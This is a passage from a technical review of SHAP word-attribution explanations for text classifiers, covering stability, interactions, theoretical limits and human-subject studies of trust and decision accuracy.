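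The test also doesn't account for favourable reviews that contain criticism. Several reviews joined by separator markers are unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews, but this seems to have done little harm. Changing the order of the sentences made no significant difference, and when a mixture repeated a sentence, the word rankings in the copies were very similar.

A test can also change something inside the model instead of editing the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed directly altered the strength of 116 of GPT-2's internal features, a technique called steering, and compared the effects on the output with the features' SHAP values. For one of their two classifiers, the correlation was 0.28 for the size of the effect and −0.16 for its direction, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other classifier gave similar results. SHAP thus had some success in identifying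 which features mattered but none in predicting the direction of their effects. The experiment tested scores for internal features, and word scores might do better or worse, but it shows that success on masked inputs need not carry over to other kinds of change.

### Stability when the wording changes

An explanation should arguably stay much the same when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, replaced about 20% of the words in film reviews with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They computed Kernel SHAP values by running the classifier 100 times per text. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between SHAP values, which is 1 for values in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated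 ones. The table gives the results for the IMDb test texts.

| Classifier | Original texts | With synonyms | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.149 | 0.134 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | 0.189 | 0.170 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.010 | 15% |

The score fell in all twelve comparisons across the three classifiers, SST-2 and IMDb, and training and test texts. But it compares different reviews with the same label, before and after the replacements, rather than a review with its own paraphrase. Low values are expected because two favourable reviews can be favourable for different reasons.

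The formula may also give a low similarity to explanations that agree. If it matches SHAP scores by their position in the text, "a wonderful film" and "this film is wonderful" would have a similarity of 0 when "wonderful" receives the entire score in both. Replacing words with synonyms reduces the vocabulary that different reviews share, and some synonyms will fit the wrong sense of a word, so similarity could fall even if every explanation were accurate. The paper's conclusion calls DistilBERT's explanations more robust to paraphrasing, although their similarity started near zero and fell by the largest proportion.

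Sakib and colleagues also masked the five words with the largest absolute SHAP values, and report an average fall in confidence of about 0.002 for RoBERTa on IMDb. Firmawan and Darnoto report a change of 0.471 for the same kind of classifier, dataset and number of tokens, which is more than 200 times as large. Some of the gap could come from ranking words by absolute value, which also selects words with large negative scores. Masking those words raises the confidence and cancels part of the fall. Kernel SHAP with 100 runs is also very noisy on long reviews, but neither reason seems enough to explain a factor of 200. Elsewhere, Sakib and colleagues describe the same measure as a correlation between SHAP totals and the classifier's outputs, so it is not certain what the 0.002 refers to.

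Changing the kind of text a classifier learns from, its domain, is a harder test than changing a few words. Firmawan and Darnoto wrote 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and used SHAP and attention to explain how classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews and on hate speech classified them. They report average rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP and 0.36 to 0.47 for attention, and conclude that SHAP is more stable across domains. However, they define the measure as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's, which would give one number for each classifier, not a separate number for each method.

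If the figures instead compare the film-review classifier with the hate-speech classifier, a high correlation is not obviously good, because the two classifiers perform different tasks and ought to use different words. DeBERTa had the lowest correlation and was the most accurate on both datasets, which could mean it had adapted best to each task.

### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

An explanation can be stable but wrong, because a method can produce consistent results without depending on the classifier. A program that always highlighted the same fifty adjectives would give identical results in every run and nearly identical results after most paraphrases. The Partition explainer's scores are also repeatable for any given tree.

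An unstable explanation can be right when the classifier is unstable. Suppose a review gets 0.90 for "positive", and changing "film" to "movie" lowers this to 0.60. With a base value of 0.50, the SHAP scores must add up to +0.40 for the first version and +0.10 for the second. An explanation that stayed the same would hide the classifier's sensitivity to a trivial change. Even if the output stays the same, a change in the scores can be correct, because the classifier may have relied on different words.

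Explaining the original text twice with different random seeds can show whether sampling accounts for a change in the explanation after paraphrasing. If the two explanations of the original differ as much as those of the original and the paraphrase, sampling alone could account for the change. If they agree closely, the next step is to replace the words whose scores changed with other real words, rather than masks, in both versions. If replacing "wonderful" with "ordinary" lowers the output by 0.30 in one version and 0.05 in the other, the classifier does treat the two versions differently, and their explanations should differ too.

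## What word scores leave out of the model's behaviour

Even exact SHAP values can fail to predict how a classifier's output changes when someone edits the text. The invented classifier for "not good film" returned 0.50 with no words, 0.40 with "not", 0.90 with "good" and 0.20 with both. The interaction of the two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

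$$v(\text{not, good})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{good})+v(\varnothing)=0.20-0.40-0.90+0.50=-0.60$$

SHAP adds half of this amount to each word's score, giving −0.40 for "not" and +0.10 for "good". Someone who sees only those two numbers cannot tell that the words interact. The table compares this classifier with another that gets the same scores.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
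| Output with no words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output with "not" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Output with "good" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Output with both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value of "not" | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| SHAP value of "good" | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Interaction | −0.60 | 0 |

The second classifier does not account for negation. In that classifier, "not" lowers the output by 0.40 and "good" raises it by 0.10, regardless of the other words in the review. Shortening the review to "good film" gives an output of 0.90 from the first classifier and 0.60 from the second. Deleting "good" instead raises the first classifier's output from 0.20 to 0.40 but lowers the second's from 0.20 to 0.10, even though their SHAP charts are identical.

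The second classifier is the additive explanation of the first, used as a classifier. Many other classifiers would get the same scores. They need only have the same base value and full output, and give an output 0.50 higher for "good" alone than for "not" alone, so the output for "good film" could be anything from 0.50 to 1. Longer texts allow far more variation, because a classifier has 1,048,576 outputs for the subsets of a 20-token text and the explanation reduces them to 21 numbers. The effect of deleting a word from the complete text has a weight of only one twentieth in that word's score.

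### Equal shares and duplicated evidence

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues worked through several models whose Shapley values are correct but unhelpful. One model multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Its expected output is zero unless every input is known, so each input gets an equal share of the result. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets 6.67. The words in the idiom "over the moon" had equal scores for the same reason, since the model's output didn't change until all three were present.

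Another of their models has one input, *x*, and returns 2 − (*x* − 1)². When *x* is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. At *x* = 1 the output is 2, so *x* gets a SHAP value of +2. A person who wants a higher output might then increase *x*, but any change from *x* = 1 lowers the output.

Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others. Without it, one possible rule would divide the total equally among all the words that ever change the output, giving −0.15 to both "not" and "good". That seems crude for a linear model, whose words have separate effects of different sizes. But Kumar and colleagues argue that for a model built on interactions, the Shapley value is no more informative than this equal split about which change to the input would matter most.

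Their best-known argument is about which value function to use. If hidden features are guessed from the visible ones, a feature the model ignores can get credit, as "Bravo" did when a language model filled the gaps. If hidden features are replaced independently of the visible ones, the scores depend on unnatural inputs. Some researchers prefer the first method because crediting a feature that stands in for another can reveal discrimination through a proxy. Others regard credit for an unused feature as an error.

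When hidden features are guessed from visible ones, the scores also depend on how many duplicates of a feature count as separate players. Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together, so either one reveals the other. The average output is 0.50 with nothing visible, 0.70 with the place name, 0.80 with "sunny" and 0.80 with everything. If the place name is one player, it gets 0.10 and "sunny" gets 0.20. If it is two, "Los" and "Angeles" get 0.067 each and "sunny" drops to 0.167, even though the classifier and the text are the same. Kumar and colleagues give the example of two fairness audits that reach different figures because only one includes a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

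*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit on any method that ranks features. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on them in opposite orders. For example, one retrained classifier might depend more on "Los" and another more on "Angeles". A method must then rank the two words differently for each classifier, rank them wrongly for one, or leave them unranked. This is a reason to expect explanations of retrained classifiers to disagree somewhat even when the scores are exact.

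These results don't rule out every use of SHAP. For a linear model with independent features, most people would accept the Shapley value as a feature's contribution. The examples also don't establish how often trained text classifiers resemble the awkward models. But negation and idioms are common in text, and in both, words do not have separate effects.

### When the scores are no better than guessing

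Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. The person might have to decide whether increasing the feature would raise the output or lower it. They measured success by sensitivity and specificity, the rates of correct answers when each of the two possibilities is true. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change from the baseline, and linear, meaning that a model without interactions gets the scores its separate parts would get. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. For any such method,

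$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would do just as well, with 0.5 on each.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score for a feature, some model has both. The score compares the input with baseline examples, many of them far away, so changing the model's behaviour far from the input can produce any score without affecting its behaviour nearby. A feature can therefore have the same score in a model whose output rises near the input and in one whose output falls there.

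The theorem requires some baseline examples outside the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, a condition neural networks meet. It also assumes that features vary continuously or take more than a few values. Tokens that are either present or absent don't meet this assumption, but a similar argument works for deletion. In a 20-token text, 95% of a word's score comes from versions in which other words are also missing. Changing the classifier's outputs for those versions could reverse the sign of the score without changing the effect of deleting the word from the full text.

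This guarantee is about the worst case, since the test must work for every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

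They did not test text classifiers, and deletion tests on film reviews give some reason to expect better results there. In those tests, masking SHAP's top words changed the output more than masking the words ranked highest by attention. However, finding a group of influential words is easier than predicting the effect of a particular edit.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering specific questions about a model's behaviour by running it on changed inputs. This can take many runs when the question covers many possible changes. In their example with ten continuous features, detecting whether the output is sensitive to them takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% success rate. Questions about text are often much narrower. Testing how removing "good" from "not good film" changes the output takes one extra run, while estimating the SHAP values of a longer review may take thousands.

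### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with a strict logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. They assumed yes-or-no features, treated all combinations as equally likely and calculated the Shapley values exactly.

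One example classifier has three features. It returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 1 is off and feature 3 is on. When only feature 2 is off, it returns 0. The values of features 1 and 2 guarantee that result, so feature 3 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still +0.125, compared with −0.25 for feature 1 and −0.375 for feature 2.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that rankings can also be completely reversed. In one example, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is on. When the first feature is off, the output is 1.5 if the second is on and −0.5 if the second is off. The calculation below explains the output when both features are on.

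| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First | 1 |
| Second | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first feature adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its average score is 0. The second feature adds 0.50 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average score is 0.25. SHAP therefore assigns all the credit to the second feature, even though it makes no difference when the first is already present.

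A text classifier with mask tokens could do the same. Suppose its output for "superb acting" is 0.80 whenever "superb" is visible, 0.90 when only "acting" is visible and 0.70 when both words are masked. SHAP then gives "superb" a score of 0 and "acting" a score of +0.10, although deleting "acting" from the review would not change the output.

Critics could object that early examples like these were rare and that they treated class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answered both objections in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. They proved that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have misleading scores, and they built examples with real-valued outputs, including smooth functions. In one family of models, the irrelevant feature's score can be as large as one likes while the relevant feature's score stays at 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values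 for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. These results don't show how common such cases are among trained text classifiers, where some combinations of words are also far more likely than others.

Some researchers who use SHAP acknowledge its limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote this defence, respond that popularity does not establish rigour.

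A stronger reply is that SHAP divides up a change in expected output and was never meant to identify which features guarantee a prediction. In the two-feature example, learning only that the second feature is on raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the score of 0.25 correctly includes that effect. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) doubts that any such interpretation could stop the scores from misleading people, since earlier work had presented a score of zero as a sign of no influence. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what a chart of "feature importance" implies. Most readers would be surprised to learn that a score of zero can result from two large effects cancelling out.

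The critics have narrowed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (July 2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed keeping Shapley's formula and replacing the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) traced the problems solely to the value function. The critics now use a value function *v*(*S*) that is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

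Létoffé and colleagues compared a tool based on this idea, nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the similarity of the two methods' top five features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The averages ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a table of iris flowers. The overview's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation holds for several datasets but not for the irises.

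The new value function would be hard to use on text. A guarantee must hold for every replacement of the hidden words, and with BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, three hidden tokens allow 27 trillion combinations. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample. Nearly every word might also count as relevant. In "a good film", replacing "a" with "hardly" could reverse the prediction, which would make "a" relevant.

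### Scoring pairs, phrases and sentences

A more direct repair is to report the interactions. The Shapley interaction index takes the calculation that gave −0.60 for "not" and "good" and averages it over all sets of other words. For tokens *i* and *j* it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

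"Film" makes no difference, so the index is −0.60 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. A variant called the Shapley-Taylor index, which Mosca and colleagues include in their review, divides the whole output among single words and groups of words. For the first classifier, it gives −0.10 to "not", +0.40 to "good" and −0.60 to the pair. For the second, it gives the same three −0.40, +0.10 and 0. Both sets add up to −0.30, and each is enough to reconstruct its classifier's outputs for every shortened version of the review.

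The drawback of scoring groups of words is the number of scores. A 20-token text has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a 512-token text has 130,816 pairs. Stopping at pairs keeps the list shorter, but it divides the effect of a three-word phrase among its pairs, much as word scores divide it among single words. If "over the moon" adds 0.60 only when complete, the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives 0.20 to each of the three pairs, although no pair has any effect without the remaining word.

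Newer estimators can handle longer texts because most interactions are negligible. SPEX, which the shapiq library includes, masks words in a pattern that lets it find the few large interactions without testing every group of words. ProxySPEX trains decision trees to imitate the model's outputs for masked texts, then reads the interactions from the trees. Both can miss the combined effect of many small interactions, and a reader still has to interpret the resulting list.

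*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduces HEDGE, which uses interactions to group words into phrases. HEDGE starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a stretch in two where the parts interact most weakly, scoring the pieces at every step. In the first classifier, "not" and "good" have an interaction of −0.60, so HEDGE would split "not good film" after "good" and keep "not good" together. SHAP's Partition explainer also uses a tree of word groups, but it builds the tree without using the classifier.

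HEDGE can help diagnose errors. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reproduces an example in which an older type of network mislabelled a sentence because it missed the interaction between "never" and "fails". HEDGE's explanation showed this mistake, but an earlier phrase-based method's explanation did not. However, HEDGE scores only unbroken stretches of text. In "I have not had a single problem", it can group "not" with "problem" only in a phrase that includes all the words between them. *PE* (2024) raises this limitation and notes that a successor designed to avoid it is slow.

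SHAP can also score whole sentences. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentence scores with token scores for four transformers on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They explained each text ten times and measured how much the top quarter of features overlapped between runs. Overlap was higher for sentences in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 12 to 67 percentage points. Much of this difference was inevitable because they allowed at least 2,048 masked versions per text. That is enough to cover every subset of sentences in a text with up to eleven sentences, which can eliminate sampling error.

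A better test compared two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. They had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of film reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. In a review of eight sentences, two random choices would match only 4% of the time, so the agreement was not due to chance. On the Wikipedia articles, however, the token rankings agreed better than the sentence rankings for all four models.

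Zafar and colleagues also found that, for half of the film reviews, a trained classifier and an untrained copy had no top sentence in common, and they counted this in favour of sentence scores. Chance is enough to explain this result, because two pairs of sentences drawn at random from the same eight have no sentence in common 54% of the time.

A score for a whole sentence includes all the interactions within it but doesn't show them individually. If "not good film" is one sentence of a longer review, its score doesn't show whether the classifier accounted for the negation.

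Even without these methods, users can find out whether an ordinary SHAP explanation has left out a lot by adding up the scores for a few shortened texts and comparing the totals with the classifier's real outputs. Mosca and colleagues mention a formal version of this check, called Shapley residuals, which measures the information that Kernel SHAP loses.

### Three senses of transparency

People who ask for a transparent classifier may want to see which parts of a text affected its output, predict what it will do with other texts, or know how the network computes its answer. SHAP's word scores mainly help with the first of these, though they only show each word's average effect across masked versions of the text.

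Researchers call the ability to predict a model's outputs simulatability. Zafar and colleagues define it as how well people can replicate the predictions using the features an explanation marks as important. Word scores can help people make these predictions if words have mostly separate effects, as in a linear classifier. When words interact, a person would have to guess the information missing from the scores, and the two classifiers for "not good film" show how wrong a reasonable guess can be.

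Word scores show almost nothing about the model's internal computation. The general form of SHAP uses only the model's outputs for masked texts, so a twelve-layer encoder and a lookup table would get the same scores if they gave the same outputs. A chart with "not" in blue doesn't show whether the network combined "not" with "good" in an early layer, a late one or not at all.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* uses attention weights to try to account for the model's internal workings. It multiplies the weights by gradients for the class being explained and sets negative gradients to zero, so no word can count against the class in the sums it uses. The paper describes the result as a proxy game, which explains the classifier only to the extent that it captures the classifier's behaviour.

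### Testing SHAP on features inside GPT-2

Another approach is to apply SHAP to internal features instead of words, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with GPT-2. At each layer, GPT-2 represents a token as a vector whose individual numbers rarely mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite such vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches a recognisable pattern. Theirs had 32,768 features for GPT-2's seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to predict a film-review sentence's sentiment from the features of its last token.

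The steering test strengthened one feature at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. In the table, importance is the rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and effects, ignoring their signs, and direction is the correlation with signs included. All the figures cover the same 116 features.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
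| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Both of SHAP's importance results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but its two directional results were not. In a separate check with ten random draws of 20 features each, no individual result was significant after correction, though the average importance for the linear classifier was again 0.26. Samples of 20 were probably too small to detect an effect of this size.

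The averaging may explain the lack of a directional result. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value in a sentence is its weight times the difference between its strength in that sentence and its average strength in 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed values over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. A feature should have nearly the same average strength in two random samples from one dataset, so the sign of the averaged value depends largely on which sample happened to have the higher average, and the value can hardly predict a direction. The classifier's weights do not have this problem, and their directional correlation was 0.41.

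The results for individual sentences fit this explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed deactivated features one at a time in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. Among the features active in a sentence, the directional correlation for these scores was 0.14 in the linear classifier and 0.09 in the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The sentence's own scores were therefore better at direction, but still weak. For importance in the neural network, the averaged scores were better, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

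The experiment also compared two different systems, since SHAP explained the small classifiers and the interventions measured what GPT-2 did. SHAP values for a linear classifier are exact, so errors in estimating them cannot explain the poor match. The classifier may recognise sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing its next word.

For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the effects of the interventions. In GPT-2, methods that largely agreed still predicted poorly what changing a feature would do, although Azhar and colleagues had taken agreement between methods as a sign that an emotion classifier had learned genuine emotional meaning.

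## What readers gain from the highlighted words

People who read a SHAP chart may like it, trust the classifier more, become better at predicting its outputs, or make better decisions about the texts. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. The outcomes can also conflict, since a chart that makes a wrong prediction look convincing increases trust but leads to a worse decision.

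How much readers like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to what else they gain from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods, including LIME and anchors, helped people predict what a model would do with new inputs. They found clear benefits in very few cases, such as LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

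### TransSHAP and its survey

Kernel SHAP takes a row of numbers as input, while BERT takes text that its own tokenizer has split into pieces. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) connects the two with a tool called TransSHAP. The tool first splits a tweet into words, emojis, exclamation marks and question marks, and gives each one a number. Kernel SHAP then creates altered versions of the tweet by replacing some of the words with random ones. BERT's tokenizer splits the words into pieces only after this step, and the classifier then labels each version. Each word therefore gets a single SHAP value, however many pieces it has. The random replacements often produce nonsense, and Kokalj and colleagues planned to use a language model to choose better replacements.

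TransSHAP also changed the chart. The SHAP display of the time showed words as arrows along a line, with longer arrows for larger effects. TransSHAP draws a bar for each word in sentence order, so a reader can see whether "not" stands next to "good". It prints the sentence underneath, with supporting words in green and opposing words in red. In the paper's example, "hate" strongly supports a negative label and "lol" slightly opposes it.

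In a comparison of the displays, 38 researchers and PhD students saw one example in three versions. Most of them had worked with classifiers or explanation methods.

| | TransSHAP | LIME | Standard SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for layout (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
| Respondents who would use it | 42.1% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Votes for best overall | 40.0% | 54.3% | 5.7% |

TransSHAP had the best layout score, but LIME ranked first overall. Both of LIME's leads are small. One is 17 respondents to 16 (44.7% to 42.1% of 38). The percentages in the overall ranking are consistent with 35 voters, of whom 19 chose LIME, 14 chose TransSHAP and 2 chose standard SHAP. Respondents' dislike of SHAP's arrows is much clearer than their preference for LIME.

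The survey measured only preference. Participants didn't have to predict the classifier's output or find a mistake, so they might have liked a neat chart of wrong scores just as much. Layout still matters, because people cannot use a chart they cannot read. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) covers a basic example, the display of SHAP and LIME explanations in right-to-left languages.

### Explaining a stand-in for BERT

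*Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models* examined trust and had more participants. Ayoub and colleagues collected 984 claims about COVID-19, 575 true and 409 false, and doubled the collection by translating each claim into German and back. They fine-tuned BERT on these claims, trained a logistic regression to imitate BERT, and used SHAP to explain the regression. They call the regression "DistilBERT", a name that normally refers to a smaller transformer.

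The regression's SHAP values follow the same formula as those for the final layer of Zhao and colleagues' CNN. Because the regression is a surrogate model, these values describe BERT only to the extent that the two models reach the same answers for similar reasons. On a larger collection of 8,560 claims, BERT classified 99.3% correctly and the regression 93.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least 5.5% of the claims. An ordinary logistic regression trained without BERT reached 93.4%, so imitating BERT made little difference to accuracy.

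The word "help" is also puzzling because it is among the top words for both a true claim and a false one. If the regression's inputs are word frequencies, "help" should push both predictions in the same direction, so it must have counted against one of them. BERT could treat "help" differently in the two sentences, but an explanation of the regression cannot show whether it did.

### Trust and willingness to share

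Ayoub and colleagues then recruited 300 people online and kept the 244 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw ten claims, five true and five false, with the model's predictions. One group of 84 saw only these, a second group of 80 also saw SHAP charts, and a third group of 80 saw the charts with sources and evidence. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their trust in each prediction and their willingness to share the claim with friends or family.

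Trust and sharing ratings were both higher with SHAP than without it (p = .031 for trust and p = .001 for sharing). Adding sources made no significant further difference, although 31% of the people who saw sources said they had based their trust on them. The table compares all three groups. A larger F means the groups differed more relative to the variation within each group.

| Claims | Trust in the prediction | Willingness to share |
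|---|---|---|
| All ten | F = 5.628, p = .004 | F = 10.730, p < .001 |
| Five false | F = 7.984, p < .001 | F = 11.918, p < .001 |
| Five true | F = 2.158, p = .118 | F = 6.208, p = .002 |

These effects are modest. Based on the published figures, the group a person was in accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in trust and 8.2% of the variation in willingness to share.

The highlighted words may not have caused all of the increase. The SHAP charts also showed the predicted probability that a claim was true, while the first group saw only "true" or "false". A prediction of 0.02 may look more trustworthy than the bare word "false", even without coloured words. The questions also began "Based on the given explanation", which could have prompted lower ratings from people who had not been given an explanation.

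More trust is useful only if people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones, and the analysis did not test this. Such a test would need a good number of wrong predictions, but at the reported accuracy of 97.2%, a random sample of ten claims would include at least one error only about a quarter of the time. The highlighted words are also weak grounds for trust, because a classifier that reads only the claim cannot check whether it is true. For the false claim that alcoholic drinks may reduce the risk of infection, the influential words were "novel", "coronavirus", "alcoholic", "help" and "reduce", none of which is evidence about alcohol and infection.

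The sharing result is more troubling because the tool is meant to limit misinformation. Ayoub and colleagues found no interaction between the type of explanation and whether a claim was true, so willingness to share probably rose for false claims too. Some participants may have meant that they would share the claim as a warning, together with the model's verdict, but the question was only about sharing "this claim".

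The paper concludes that explanations improved trust more for false claims than for true ones. When the two were tested separately, only the result for false claims was significant. But the study found no interaction, so it does not show a reliable difference between them.

In *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors*, Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023) surveyed 1,052 people who were shown the output of dEFEND, a fake news detector that explains its predictions without SHAP. Trust in the detector was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use it. People with little confidence in their own ability to spot fake news were also more likely to want it, and they may be the least likely to notice its mistakes. A survey cannot show that raising trust would increase use.

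### More confidence, no better decisions

In the largest recent test of Shapley explanations with human participants, people were more confident with the explanations but no more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases were rows of tabular data about subjects such as fraud, credit and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score and decided whether each case was a risk. In most reviews they also saw a chart and written reasons based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in missing features.

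None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no effect. Three versions clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The version that raised confidence most fills in missing features with values that fit the visible ones, much as a language model fills in missing words.

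The two versions that raised confidence most were also the hardest to compute accurately. To save time, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to predict the Shapley values. For most versions, the network picked the same top feature as a long run of Kernel SHAP in 80% to 90% of cases, but for these two it did so in only 63% and 53%.

The study's accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the largest effect on confidence, the published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with one. Higher confidence does not prove that people followed the model's mistakes more often.

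The results also showed that good scores on deletion tests, which researchers use to compare explanations, did not predict that analysts would find an explanation clearer or feel more confident. Analysts tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that language tasks may give different results, because words carry meaning differently from columns of a table.

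### Predicting and changing a classifier's output

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 participants with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people alone get right about 60% of the time. Participants guessed the classifier's label for a review, then edited the review to change the label without altering the experience it described. They could see the classifier's output update as they typed. After every two practice reviews with an explanation, they did one test review without one.

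For BERT, the study compared LIME and Integrated Gradients with a linear surrogate but did not test SHAP. The surrogate was trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews and matched its label 88.2% of the time. One group saw words highlighted according to the surrogate's weights, and another also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in the test |
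|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of BERT's labels. Highlights from Integrated Gradients helped people change more labels while the highlights were visible, but this advantage disappeared in the test. Only the group with the word list clearly kept its advantage. Those participants had learned something about BERT that they could apply to a new review, even though they did not get significantly better at predicting its label.

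People also paid attention to highlights that did not help. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions replaced a word from the most strongly highlighted fifth, but participants changed no more labels than the group without explanations.

The success of the linear surrogate gives some support to Ayoub and colleagues' approach. But Arora and colleagues' participants tried their edits on BERT itself, so they could discover where the surrogate was wrong. Participants in the COVID-19 study had no such opportunity. A global SHAP chart that kept the direction of each word's effect might work like Arora and colleagues' word list, but this would need to be tested.

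Newer studies often replace the human participants with a language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an automated judge predicted a model's answers to altered questions. Highlighting individual words barely improved its predictions or made them worse, while highlighting sentences helped most among the attribution methods. This fits the problem of missing context, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can work out the answer without using the explanation. Such results are therefore weaker evidence of what people would gain than studies with human participants.

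### Judging the texts themselves

A reader who wants to know whether a review is fake has a different goal from one who wants to predict the classifier's output. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has the text. The explanation is computed from the text and the prediction, so it adds no information about the right answer. It can help real readers only by drawing attention to something they missed or by changing how they use the information they have.

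Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people saw a classifier's prediction with or without an explanation. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Word highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but randomly placed highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which words were highlighted.

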